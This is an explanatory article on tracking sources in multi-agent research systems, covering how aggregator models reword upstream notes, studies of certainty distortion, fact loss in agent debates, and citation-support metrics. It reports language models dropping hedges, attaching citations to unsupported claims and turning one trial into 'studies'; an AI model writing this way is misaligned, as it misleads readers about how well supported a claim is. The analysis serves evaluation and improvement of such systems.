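# Keeping track of sources when a final model rewrites other models' findings

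## How several models produce one answer, and what a source record is for

A deep research system answers a question by searching the web or a document collection, reading what it finds and writing a report with citations. Most divide the work among several language models, or several copies of one model. Upstream agents search, read and take notes. A final model, the aggregator, turns their notes into the answer the user sees.

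*ViDR* (2026) traces the design from STORM, an early program that wrote Wikipedia-style articles from retrieved sources, through open-source projects such as GPT-Researcher to the commercial products of OpenAI and Google. Developers accept the added complexity because these systems find more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test, but that multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. The test was Anthropic's own and the models are now old, but one of the company's reasons for using several agents still holds. Some questions need more reading than fits into one model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

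### From search to notes to answer

A lead agent, often the same model that later writes the answer, usually plans the work by splitting the question into smaller ones and giving each to an upstream agent. That agent sends queries to a search tool, gets back pages or excerpts, and condenses them into notes. The lead agent reads the notes and decides whether to request more searches. Once the notes are sufficient, the aggregator writes the answer. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) describes this as the general architecture of such systems, with a review agent at the end that checks whether each claim has a source.

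*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these three systems led the open-source ranking of DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of such reports. All three have a searcher that compresses what the search engine returns, a researcher that writes notes, and an orchestrator that assembles the report. In MS-Agent, GPT-5 nano summarises single pages, GPT-5 mini drafts chapters and GPT-5 finishes the report, so the strongest model works from text that weaker models have already condensed. In AI-Q, the search service returns the top three pages for a query plus a model-written answer that summarises them. The researcher receives both, so it may quote the model's summary instead of a source page.

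One example is Munin, a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own machines. It retrieves about 100 candidate papers, selects 25 to 30 to read in full, and goes from notes to outline to sections in about 35 model calls. *MuninAI*, a paper by its developers (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026), identifies three steps that lose information: from quote to note, from note to section prose, and from section prose to finished document.

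The number of steps in which a model uses its own wording greatly affects how easy the result is to check. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) call a step generative if it can change its input or add to it, and non-generative if it only passes on unmodified stretches of text. By this definition, retrieval followed by one model that writes the answer is single-step generation, because only the model generates. A chain in which models read other models' notes is multi-step generation. After single-step generation, a checker can compare the answer with the source text, and any hallucination (content that a model adds and that its input does not support) must have come from the one model. After multi-step generation, the same comparison still reveals a hallucination but no longer shows which step introduced it. Each extra step is also another chance for a model to hallucinate.

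Metropolitansky and Larson grant that multi-step generation has an advantage when the sources are too long for one model. A single-step system has to cut them or pick from them, which also loses information. But the chains in multi-step generation can get very long. One process in their study produced over 100,000 intermediate texts.

### Several models, one question

A simpler variant does without the division of labour. Several models answer the same question and one model merges their answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, stack this in layers, so that each model reads all the answers from the layer before and writes its own. They define the output of layer *i*, which has *n* models, as

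y_i = ⊕_{j=1…n} [A_{i,j}(x_i)] + x_1, with x_{i+1} = y_i

Here x_1 is the user's prompt, A_{i,j}(x_i) is the text that model *j* of the layer produces, the plus sign joins texts end to end, and ⊕ means placing all the answers under a merging prompt. The formula combines only text and has no term for where an answer came from or how sure its model was.

The merging prompt has the same gap. It includes a warning that some of the answers may be "biased or incorrect", an instruction not simply to copy them, and a demand for a refined, comprehensive and coherent reply. It does not mention sources or tell the aggregator to keep a doubt that one of the answers expressed. Wang and colleagues were not building a research tool, however. They tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions on which a GPT-4 judge picks the better of two answers, and their method scored 65.1% against 57.5%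 for GPT-4o, the previous leader. The judge's preference does not measure whether the merged answer has evidence behind it. Merging also beat a version in which the same model only picked the best of the answers. This is a problem for tracking sources, because no upstream model wrote the preferred text.

Later systems still use this recipe. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) includes a close adaptation of the prompt as a baseline. *Attention-MoA* (2026), a later design, has models comment on one another's answers and still passes those comments as plain text. Perplexity sells a version called Model Council, which puts one question to three models and uses a separate model to merge the answers and mark where they agree, according to Design Compass (2026), in *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs*. At launch the three included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, as *Perplexity Launches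 “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* reports. Marking agreement is better than hiding disagreement, but three models can agree because they all learnt from the same page.

### What passes from one step to the next

The steps mostly pass plain text to each other, sometimes with citation numbers in it. Papers use different names for the steps, which makes the literature confusing. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026), the "aggregator" is a middle model that merges snippets into a short report on each task, and a "writer" does the final merge. Wang and colleagues call the last model the "aggregator" and the earlier models "proposers".

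| System | Upstream agents | Last model | What ties the text to its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | searcher, researcher | orchestrator | numbers that lead to web addresses |
| MS-Agent | searcher, researcher | orchestrator, editing a reporter's draft | note IDs; each note lists its sources |
| TrajectoryKit | searcher, researcher | orchestrator | no markers in the researchers' notes |
| Câmara and colleagues | reader, "aggregator" | writer | an ID computed from the web address |
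| Claude's Research feature | subagents | lead agent | a citation agent adds citations after the writing |
| Mixture-of-Agents | proposers | aggregator | nothing |

Câmara and colleagues write that their identifiers let a reader trace every claim in the report. A reader can trace a claim only as far as the source document, and only if each model along the way copies the identifier and puts it beside the right sentence. MS-Agent adds another step, which sometimes fails. Hirsch and colleagues found final reports that cited the ID of an internal note, which no reader can look up.

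Anthropic's order of work carries a different risk. Its citation agent receives the finished report together with the documents and looks for the places where citations belong, so it has to find a page that fits a sentence already written. Anthropic describes the step as ensuring proper attribution, but this is a statement of purpose, not a measured result. In the same post, Anthropic recommends avoiding a "game of telephone" by having subagents save their work to files and pass on references to it, so that no agent has to retell it. Munin goes further. Each of its notes is a record with separate fields, including one for the supporting quote, and the model that writes the report drafts from the quotes.

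### An invented example

In an invented example, a farmer asks whether an additive raises wheat yields, and three upstream agents each submit a note.

- Note A: "one trial of 40 plots suggests the additive may raise wheat yield by about 4% [1]"
- Note B, without a source: "gains last several seasons"
- Note C: "a trade magazine reports a 4% gain [2]"

The magazine's only source is trial [1]. The aggregator writes:

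"Studies show that the additive raises wheat yields by 4%, with gains that last for years [1][2]."

The sentence has three faults. First, it drops the hedges in note A, words such as "suggests" and "may" that mark uncertainty. Changing how sure a text sounds in this way is called certainty distortion. Second, it puts two citations on note B's claim, which had no source. Third, it counts one trial as several studies. Claim laundering is the general name for rewriting an unsupported claim so that it reads like a supported one.

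### True, supported and cited

A claim is one statement that can be checked by itself. The farmer's sentence makes at least three claims: the additive raises yields by 4%, the gains last for years, and more than one study shows this. A reader can ask whether a claim is true, whether the evidence supports it and whether it has a citation. The answer is yes to some of these questions and no to others more often than one would expect.

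A passage supports, or entails, a claim if the passage, when true, makes the claim true. Automatic checkers estimate entailment, and they need a threshold for counting a claim as supported. Metropolitansky and Larson call a claim "Fully Supported" only when the source text strongly implies all of it, so that a careful reader would infer it without assumptions or outside knowledge. Sometimes this takes several passages. In their example, three notes separately describe a company's purchase of a startup in 2020, a second purchase that year, and a plan to expand into healthcare. Together, but not individually, the notes support the claim that the company bought two startups as part of that expansion.

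A claim can be **true but unsupported**. The additive's gains may last several seasons, and a ten-year trial that none of the agents found might prove it. The claim is still unsupported because none of the evidence the system had backs it, and the farmer has no way to tell whether the guess is right.

**Cited but unsupported.** The final text cites [1] and [2] for the same claim, but neither source supports it. Hirsch and colleagues found a case of this in AI-Q. The search service's ready-made answer stated that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages contained that commitment. The researcher repeated it in a note and attached the addresses of real articles, and the orchestrator summarised the note accurately, including its citations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) attributes part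 of the general problem to search tools choosing pages by similarity of topic. A search for the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom brings up papers on that treatment and symptom, including papers that refute the claim.

A claim can be **supported but uncited**. If the aggregator had written "one small trial found a gain of about 4%" without the [1], the claim would still have had good evidence, but the farmer could not have reached it. Hirsch and colleagues rightly distinguish this error from hallucination, because fixing it only requires attaching evidence that already exists.

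A claim can also be supported by one document but cited to another. One AI-Q researcher gave figures for pension funds' infrastructure holdings that were present in its input documents, but cited only an OECD report that did not support them. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their own citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Both measure how well citations and claims match, not whether the claims are true.

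### What a source record is for

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. Many systems already log their queries, the pages they retrieved and the code they ran. Rasheed and colleagues argue that these logs are the wrong kind of record for judging a claim, as is W3C PROV, a web standard for describing which people, programs and files helped produce something. Such records show how the output was produced, but not which evidence supports which sentence. A log of the wheat case would show nothing wrong. It would record that the agents searched, opened the trial and the magazine, and filed three notes, and that the aggregator wrote an answer with two citations.

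A claim-level record would link both the 4% and the magazine to trial [1], and would show no source for the lasting gains. The farmer could then check the one claim that worries him without repeating the research. A developer could use the same links to trace a bad sentence back to the step that probably introduced it, which Metropolitansky and Larson call error localization. If the 40 plots were badly chosen, a flawless record would still lead to the trial, but it wouldn't make the trial any better.

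The aggregator also needs the record, and needs it before anyone else does. It receives notes A and B as two pieces of fluent text, and if the only difference between them is a bracketed number, the distinction is easy to miss. A support status would make the difference explicit by labelling each claim according to whether an agent quoted it, inferred it, found it contested or had no source for it. Munin attaches a similar label to every citation, recording whether the system read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a report that cites 100 sources, 70 of which the system read only as abstracts. Without the label, its reference list looks just like that of a report based on 100 full readings.

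## How rewriting makes an unsupported claim sound established

The only number in the aggregator's sentence about wheat is correct, since the trial did find a gain of about 4%. Someone who checked only the topic and figures against the notes would find nothing wrong. The problems are in the smaller words. Showing all of them requires adding one more note to the example, D, from an agent that found a field test with no gain on sandy soil. The aggregator left this note out.

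| Change | In the notes | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge dropped | "may raise", "about 4%" | "raises", "4%" |
| Verb strengthened | "suggests" | "show" |
| Detail added | one trial | "studies" |
| Qualification removed | 40 plots | nothing |
| Dissent removed | no gain on sandy soil | nothing |
| Citation stretched | lasting gains, without a source | lasting gains, with two citations |

Most of these edits could pass for good style, since human editors often cut hedges and join thin sentences. But cutting "suggests" and "may" leads the farmer to overrate a real trial, and if the 40 plots and the sandy soil are left out, he can't tell whether the result applies to his fields. The stretched citation does the most harm because it makes the lasting gains look supported when no agent had evidence for them. Turning one trial into "studies" is a small case of fabricated consensus, which is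 covered later with the checking of drafts.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. One radiologist had written that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", which a model changed to a heart of normal size. A finding that one profession was better at matching faces, originally hedged with "to the best of our knowledge", became a "notable breakthrough" of "unparalleled precision". Another rewrite replaced the numbers of patients who stopped each of two treatments because of bleeding, 242 and 95, with "significantly more patients".

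### Why nobody can recover the difference from the text

Suppose two systems receive the farmer's question. In the first, an agent reads a ten-year trial and notes, with a citation, that the gains last several seasons. In the second, an agent writes the same words from memory. Each system's aggregator then writes "with gains that last for years" and adds a citation. The sentences are identical, so neither a reader nor a program that sees only the sentence can tell which system used the trial.

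In mathematical terms, the rewriting is a function *f* that turns a note into a sentence. If f(sourced note) = f(sourceless note) = s, then no function of *s* alone can give the right answer for both notes. Most rewriting is less clean than this and leaves some hints, so it helps to put the argument in terms of odds:

odds(no source, given s) = odds(no source) × P(s | no source) / P(s | source)

The last fraction measures how much a reader can learn from the sentence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one note in five lacks a source, so the odds that a note is sourceless start at 1 to 4. If the aggregator is equally likely to write a flat, cited sentence from either sort of note, the fraction is 1, the odds stay at 1 to 4, and the reader learns nothing. A more careful aggregator might write such a sentence from 80% of its sourced notes and only 10% of its sourceless ones. The fraction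 is then 1/8 and the odds drop to 1 to 32, which gives the reader good reason to trust flat, cited sentences. Smoothing the prose pushes the fraction towards 1, so the reader learns less from how a sentence is written.

Adding more models at the end doesn't help by itself. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing a text further can't add information about an earlier stage. A model that polishes the answer, or rates how well supported it sounds, can't restore the lost distinction between supported and unsupported claims unless it sees something besides the answer.

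A citation agent can also search for a page that fits the finished sentence. If it finds the ten-year trial, the claim now has support and the farmer is better off. If it finds a page on the same topic that doesn't establish the claim, the farmer gets a sentence that looks just as well supported. If it finds nothing, it can't tell whether the source never existed or the search missed it.

Once good evidence turns up, a claim's origin no longer matters for judging whether that claim is true. It still matters to the developer, whose agent writes from memory and will do it again. A page chosen because it agrees with the claim is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a search for agreement will often succeed for false claims too and will tend to miss the test on sandy soil.

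This loss is in the text of the finished answer. If the system stored its notes, someone can still go back to them, but the loss becomes permanent when people keep or read only the answer.

### How often models change the certainty of a text

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion with a function c(x), which gives the certainty that a text *x* expresses on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original x_o and a model's rewrite x_M, the change is

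δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which certainty changed (δ ≠ 0), regardless of how much. Increases and decreases are also counted separately.

The certainty a text expresses, c(x), can't be measured directly, and earlier programs that scored each text by itself weren't sensitive enough. One of them gave a certainty of 0.997 to a sentence with "suggested" and 0.999 to the same sentence with "strongly support". Belem and colleagues therefore compare texts in pairs. GPT-5.4 mini receives the original and the rewrite unlabeled, reasons about which wording is more certain, and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison in reverse order. If both answers favor the same text but differ in strength, the milder one counts. If they favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

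To check this judge, the researchers recruited 138 people, kept 129 after quality checks, and had them compare 240 pairs. The annotators did not agree much with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Because there was no firm human verdict, the judge could only be tested against the average opinion. Its correlation with that average was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the typical annotator.

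I would trust such a judge to compare models and tasks over hundreds of sentences, and much less to rule on any single one.

In an early test on pairs built to be equally certain, a version of this comparison still rated one item as more certain in 13 out of 100 cases, so part of any rate it reports is noise.

Five models paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for words such as "suggests". They also rewrote the findings as a *New York Times* journalist might, and the X-ray sentences in plain language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

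| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

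Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. This is partly because a very tentative sentence has more room to go up than down. But by the same reasoning, the models should have lowered the certainty of very confident sentences just as often, and they didn't. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentative scientific findings, but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident.

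These are small, cheap models, the kind developers often use for notes. Larger models did better in some families. On news-style rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) was no better than nano. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus and Haiku had almost the same rate.

An aggregator rarely rewrites one sentence at a time, so tests on longer texts are closer to what it does. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts or summarise each in one sentence, and found that 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty. Changes were less common than for single sentences but more often increased certainty, with increases 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. For whole X-ray reports, the rate of change was only 2% to 5%. The judge had to match each claim to its counterpart before comparing the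 two, and nobody has checked that step against human readers as thoroughly as the sentence-level judge.

When a model paraphrased its own output five times, the scientific findings changed mostly in the first round and then settled, but the X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Compared with the originals, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly flat. This may be because the X-ray sentences contain about three times as many markers of doubt per hundred words, which leaves more to remove, though Belem and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. A claim that goes from note to section to finished document is rewritten several times, and if it comes from a field that hedges as heavily as radiology, each rewrite may remove a little more doubt.

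### When the text becomes less certain

Rewriting can also add doubt. Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. In one scientific passage, higher yields were "shown to be more effective" at saving land when combined with other measures, and the model changed "shown" to "the results suggest". In another, a recommendation to exercise for at least 20 minutes became something that "is suggested".

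This does harm too, because a clinician may put off acting on a clear finding and the farmer may ignore good advice. It also hides the difference between sourced and unsourced notes. If the aggregator writes "may" in front of both a well-tested result and a guess, the word no longer helps readers tell them apart.

Rewriting can also make a text seem more authoritative without making its verbs more confident. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) asked a language model which of 74 long Japanese medical videos were sound. The model judged one of the 64 misleading videos to be sound when it read full transcripts, and 32 when it read summaries written by another model.

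Words of certainty and words of doubt both became rarer in the summaries, so the summaries had not simply become more assertive. They lost the signs of a person talking, such as "kind of", "I wonder", emotional language, and references to people and time. Institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text. Wake and colleagues think these changes made shaky claims look like orderly explanations.

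The study is small, and one author assigned all the labels. The model that judged the videos also rejected six of the ten sound ones when it had full transcripts, but only two when it had summaries, so part of the change is that it accepted more videos in general. Still, the result suggests that counting hedges may not be a reliable way to detect laundering.

### What disappears when agents confer

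In many systems, the agents read and answer one another before the final model writes the report, so one agent can catch another's mistake. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evidence is retained through such exchanges.

The researchers took 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 disputed questions from the news. They had GPT-5 break the background of each into single facts and mark as critical any fact whose omission could change how somebody judges the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then discussed the question for three rounds, and after each round a model listed the facts that their messages still contained.

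Before the discussion, the agents could state nearly everything they had received. After three rounds, 21.7% to 72.4% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. The agents' positions converged over the same rounds, so they seem to have reasoned their way to agreement even though much of the evidence has dropped out, which is what the title refers to.

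In the study, GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds about the news questions lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they didn't read each other's work, and 67.8% when they all read one another's. So most of the loss comes from the exchange, as agents respond to, summarise and go along with one another.

General statements survived more often than details. On a scale of abstraction from 1 to 5, the surviving facts averaged 2.73 and the lost ones 2.33, a modest but statistically significant difference. In a discussion of universal basic income, the agents began with separate pieces of evidence and conditions and ended with a broad consensus that left them out. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the moral cases and 58.4% of the news cases, even though each fact was true. In the wheat example, the final text would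 keep the 4% figure but omit the 40 plots and the sandy soil.

Wan and colleagues also gave the group moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. The group got 19.2% of them wrong. Wan and colleagues attribute these errors to the lost facts, though the starting positions they assigned may also have contributed.

Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but didn't preserve many more facts. Mixing models from three companies preserved 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a mix of GPT models, so variety reduced the loss but didn't prevent it.

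Wan and colleagues grant that some loss is just ordinary summarising, and human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical. Debates about moral dilemmas also differ from research with citations. But the layers of Mixture-of-Agents have a similar structure to those debates. An aggregator that receives only the last round can't restore a caveat that is no longer in any agent's output, and the agreement among several models looks like a good reason to write with confidence.

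### Fewer hallucinations, and fewer facts

There is evidence that passing a text from model to model also removes errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. They split each answer into claims and scored it for hallucination from 0 to 1, based on how closely the claims matched a set of reference facts and on a judging model's verdict.

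In the chains of three models, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. A model can lower its hallucination score by deleting or blurring claims, and some of the claims it deletes are correct. From one model to the next, 35.2% of the claims that the researchers tracked were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong. Another 21.3% were hallucinations that survived, and 7.3% were hallucinations that got worse. Models deleted 11.4% of the claims and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning they spoiled or removed something true.

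The drop in accuracy is small, and the drop in the hallucination score should be interpreted with some caution. The average for each model matches the average for its position in the chain to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always wrote third. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences between the models. A separate comparison of six orders suggests that these differences don't explain all of it, because chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still finished at 0.326 and 0.338. The score also depends partly on wording, so a false claim phrased like a reference fact can score well.

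The agents in these chains had no documents to consult. A single model with retrieval had a worse hallucination score than the chain but higher accuracy, 0.798 or 0.815 (the paper gives both figures). A research system can therefore lose true and useful detail while its hallucination score falls, and a developer who tracks only that score would miss the loss.

Models also make larger changes to content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and crystallography files. Each edit was paired with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into one file per category and then merging the files, so a perfect model would end up with the original. After twenty such steps, the three best models had lost or damaged about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all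 19 was about 50%.

About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least ten points out of a hundred, with near-perfect rounds in between. A developer who spot-checks a handful of outputs could easily see only good ones. The damage in the weaker models was mostly missing content, while in the strongest ones it was mostly content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice. Splitting, merging and classifying were harder than local edits, and merging is an aggregator's main task. Giving the models basic file-editing tools didn't help.

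Laban and colleagues measured only content, not certainty. They also tested twenty successive edits to one document, which is more than most reports go through. After the first two edits, the three best models still had 94% to 97% of the content intact.

### What might cause it

Shortening explains some of the added certainty, because "may" and "suggests" are easy words to cut, but it leaves a lot unexplained. In a regression by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites raised certainty more often, but news-style rewriting still had its own effect after they controlled for length and similarity of meaning. They then looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length. In the news task, several models still raised the certainty of about 45% to 55% of these.

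A second possible explanation, with partial support, is that models follow the conventions of a genre. When asked to write like a journalist, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini used openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", whereas GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original's "we find". Human journalists also write this way, but by the same judge's count, their news versions of these findings changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other aims and more context. Genre also can't explain why models distort certainty when asked for a plain paraphrase.

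Belem and colleagues asked the models for their views on the scientific findings and found almost no relation between belief and distortion (a correlation of about −0.1), which suggests that models don't strengthen claims because they already believe them. Removing randomness from word choice made distortion more common. With greedy decoding, where a model always picks the likeliest next word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the extra cases made the claim stronger. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to get more faithful text may get more confident text instead.

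The remaining possible explanation is training. Companies tune their models on human ratings, and if raters prefer decisive answers, models may learn to drop doubts. Earlier work on question answering, which Belem and colleagues cite, found that a preference for words of certainty appeared after this kind of training. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on rewriting, for instance by comparing the same model before and after tuning.

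The effect of prompts that demand a conclusion is also untested here. The rise from paraphrase to news style shows that the instruction matters, but the news-style instruction changes the genre as well as demanding a clear message. A controlled test would give an aggregator the same notes twice and allow it to answer "the evidence doesn't settle this" in only one of the runs. Developers could run this test on their own systems at little cost.

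### Asking the model to keep the doubt

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a faithful rewrite. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their scientific tasks, one after another: keep the meaning, don't hallucinate, and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average rate of distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news style.

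The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by about the same amount. Only the request to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. With that request, about 40% of the individual rewrites still changed the certainty, some up and some down, but on average the rewrites were roughly as certain as the originals. A developer who checked only the average would miss these changes and think the problem was solved, but they matter because readers rely on individual sentences.

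The instruction is worth adding because it takes only one line of text. Belem and colleagues suggest stronger measures, such as showing the model examples or comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that shift from it, but they didn't test them.

Even an aggregator that kept each note's certainty exactly as written would fix only part of the wheat sentence. It would keep the "suggests" and the "may" from note A, but note B has no hedge to keep. The upstream agent wrote "gains last several seasons" as flatly as if it had read the ten-year trial, so the farmer would still get the same flat statement.

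## Measuring how much of a finished answer is supported

The sentence about wheat passes the simplest test of sourcing: it has two citations, and both links open. To discover that neither source supports the lasting gains, someone has to check each claim in the sentence against the trial and the magazine. Doing this for a whole report takes six steps. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, decides which ones need a citation, matches citations to claims, fetches the cited passages, judges whether each passage entails its claim, and has people check a sample of the verdicts. Software can do the first five. But each step involves a choice that affects the score, and some of these choices change it by more than the difference between rival products.

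### Splitting the answer and deciding what needs a citation

A score can count supported sentences or supported claims. The wheat sentence contains three claims, and a fairly lenient judge would accept the 4% but reject the lasting gains and the plural "studies". The score is 1 out of 3 if we count claims. If we count sentences, it is 0 out of 1 when the judge requires support for the whole sentence, and 1 out of 1 when partial support is enough.

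*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) splits reports by sentence. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract separate statements and the web addresses cited for them. When several statements with the same address give the same fact, the model keeps only one. Otherwise, a report could get credit three times for repeating one well-sourced figure in its summary, body and conclusion.

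Headings, recommendations and common knowledge (wheat is a cereal) usually don't need a source, and an evaluator who counts them as if they did will get a lower recall. It is best to write down which kinds of statements need a source before scoring.

Many tests, including those by Du and colleagues and by Onweller and colleagues, avoid the decision by looking only at statements that already have a citation. If the aggregator had left the lasting gains without a citation, neither of these two tests would have counted them. ReportBench, a 2025 test built from published survey articles, checks cited statements against their sources and looks up uncited ones on the web, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research. An uncited statement that passes the web lookup may well be true, but the reader still has no source for it.

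### Matching citations and fetching the pages

Onweller and colleagues match citations to sentences with an ordinary program rather than a language model, so the result is the same every time. The program finds numbered references, footnotes and links in the report's formatting code. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports only the last sentence. This rule gives a score of 1 out of 4, whereas tying each citation only to its own sentence would give 1 out of 1. The rule is reasonable because writers do use one citation for several sentences, but it penalises reports whose citations are meant to cover fewer sentences than the rule assumes.

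A claim with more than one citation raises a similar problem, because the judge can read the cited pages together or one at a time. For instance, the earlier claim about the two startups was supported only by three notes taken together. Reading the pages together suits recall, which measures whether the reader can find the support at all. Precision requires a separate verdict on each page, so a claim can count fully towards recall even if all its citations fail on precision.

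The share of citations that support their claims depends on whether links that don't open count as failures. If 10 out of 100 citations don't open and 60 of the rest support their claims, the share is 60% with the unopened links included and 67% without them. Onweller and colleagues count a link as failed if the page is missing, times out or blocks access, which includes paywalls, although an article behind a paywall may support its claim. This hardly matters for strong models such as GPT-5.4, which had one failed link in 2,159, but it matters more for Llama 4 Maverick, where 19.2% of links failed.

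Pages can change between the agent's reading and the evaluator's, so it helps to save a copy when the agent first opens the page. The judge may also see only part of the page. Onweller and colleagues cut the text to 5,000 characters, less than a thousand words, when checking whether a page is on the right topic. They don't give a limit for their fact check, but the same cut there would make the judge fail any claim whose evidence comes late in a long document.

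### Judging support, and checking the judge

The judge is usually a language model, and its verdicts depend on its instructions. Du and colleagues have it decide whether the page gives sufficient evidence for the statement. Onweller and colleagues have it pass a claim if the page supports it or is "consistent" with it, and fail the claim if the page contradicts it, leaves it out or leaves it uncertain. Those last instructions conflict when a page doesn't address the claim. For example, a trial report that never mentions later seasons is consistent with a claim of lasting gains, but it also leaves that claim out. Both tests give only a yes or no, so the judge has to either pass or fail a half-supported claim. Neither test measures expressed certainty, which needs a separate comparison like the one described above.

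The choice of judge can greatly change the scores. *DRACO* (2026), a test by the search company Perplexity, had three models grade the same answers against the same lists of criteria. Perplexity's own product scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top four systems came out in the same order each time, so rankings are safer to rely on than scores, but the order lower down did change. OpenAI's o3 research agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini judged, but lost to it by 9.3 points when Claude Sonnet did. This may be because models are known to favour text like their own.

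People therefore need to check some of the verdicts. Du and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human annotators on 100 pairs of statements and pages. It agreed with 96% of the human verdicts of "support" and 92% of those of "not support". These rates make it possible to correct a score. If *p* is the true share of supported pairs and *q* the share that the judge accepts, then

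q = 0.96p + 0.08(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.08) / 0.88

The correction changes a judged score of 80% to 82%, and one of 40% to 36%. But the rates used in the correction are uncertain. If half of the 100 pairs were unsupported, the 92% is based on 50 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. At 81%, a judged score of 40% would be corrected to only 27%. So a small human sample is enough to confirm that a decent report is decent, but it leaves a lot of doubt about a bad one.

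Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand, but they don't name the judge or report how often they agreed with it. A sample for hand review should include many claims that the judge accepted, because any laundered claims it missed will be among them.

The result also depends on what annotators check the answer against. In one task, Hirsch and colleagues asked annotators whether a sentence from a report matched the agents' notes, the research plan and a list of web addresses the agents had verified. The annotators didn't need to open any web pages, and the guidelines advised them to search for paraphrases as well as exact words. This is a good way to test whether the final model was faithful to its input. However, the invented Space Force commitment described earlier would pass this check, because it was already in a researcher's note.

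### Coverage, recall and precision

Let *N* be the set of claims that need a citation, and *P* the set of all pairs (c, s) in which claim *c* cites source *s*. Then

coverage = (claims in *N* with at least one citation) / (claims in *N*)

citation recall = (claims in *N* that their own citations support) / (claims in *N*)

citation precision = (pairs in *P* where *s* supports *c*) / (pairs in *P*)

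In an invented report, ten claims need citations and eight have them. There are twelve citations in all.

| Claims | Number | Their citations | Citations that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Cited but unsupported | 3 | 4 | 0 |
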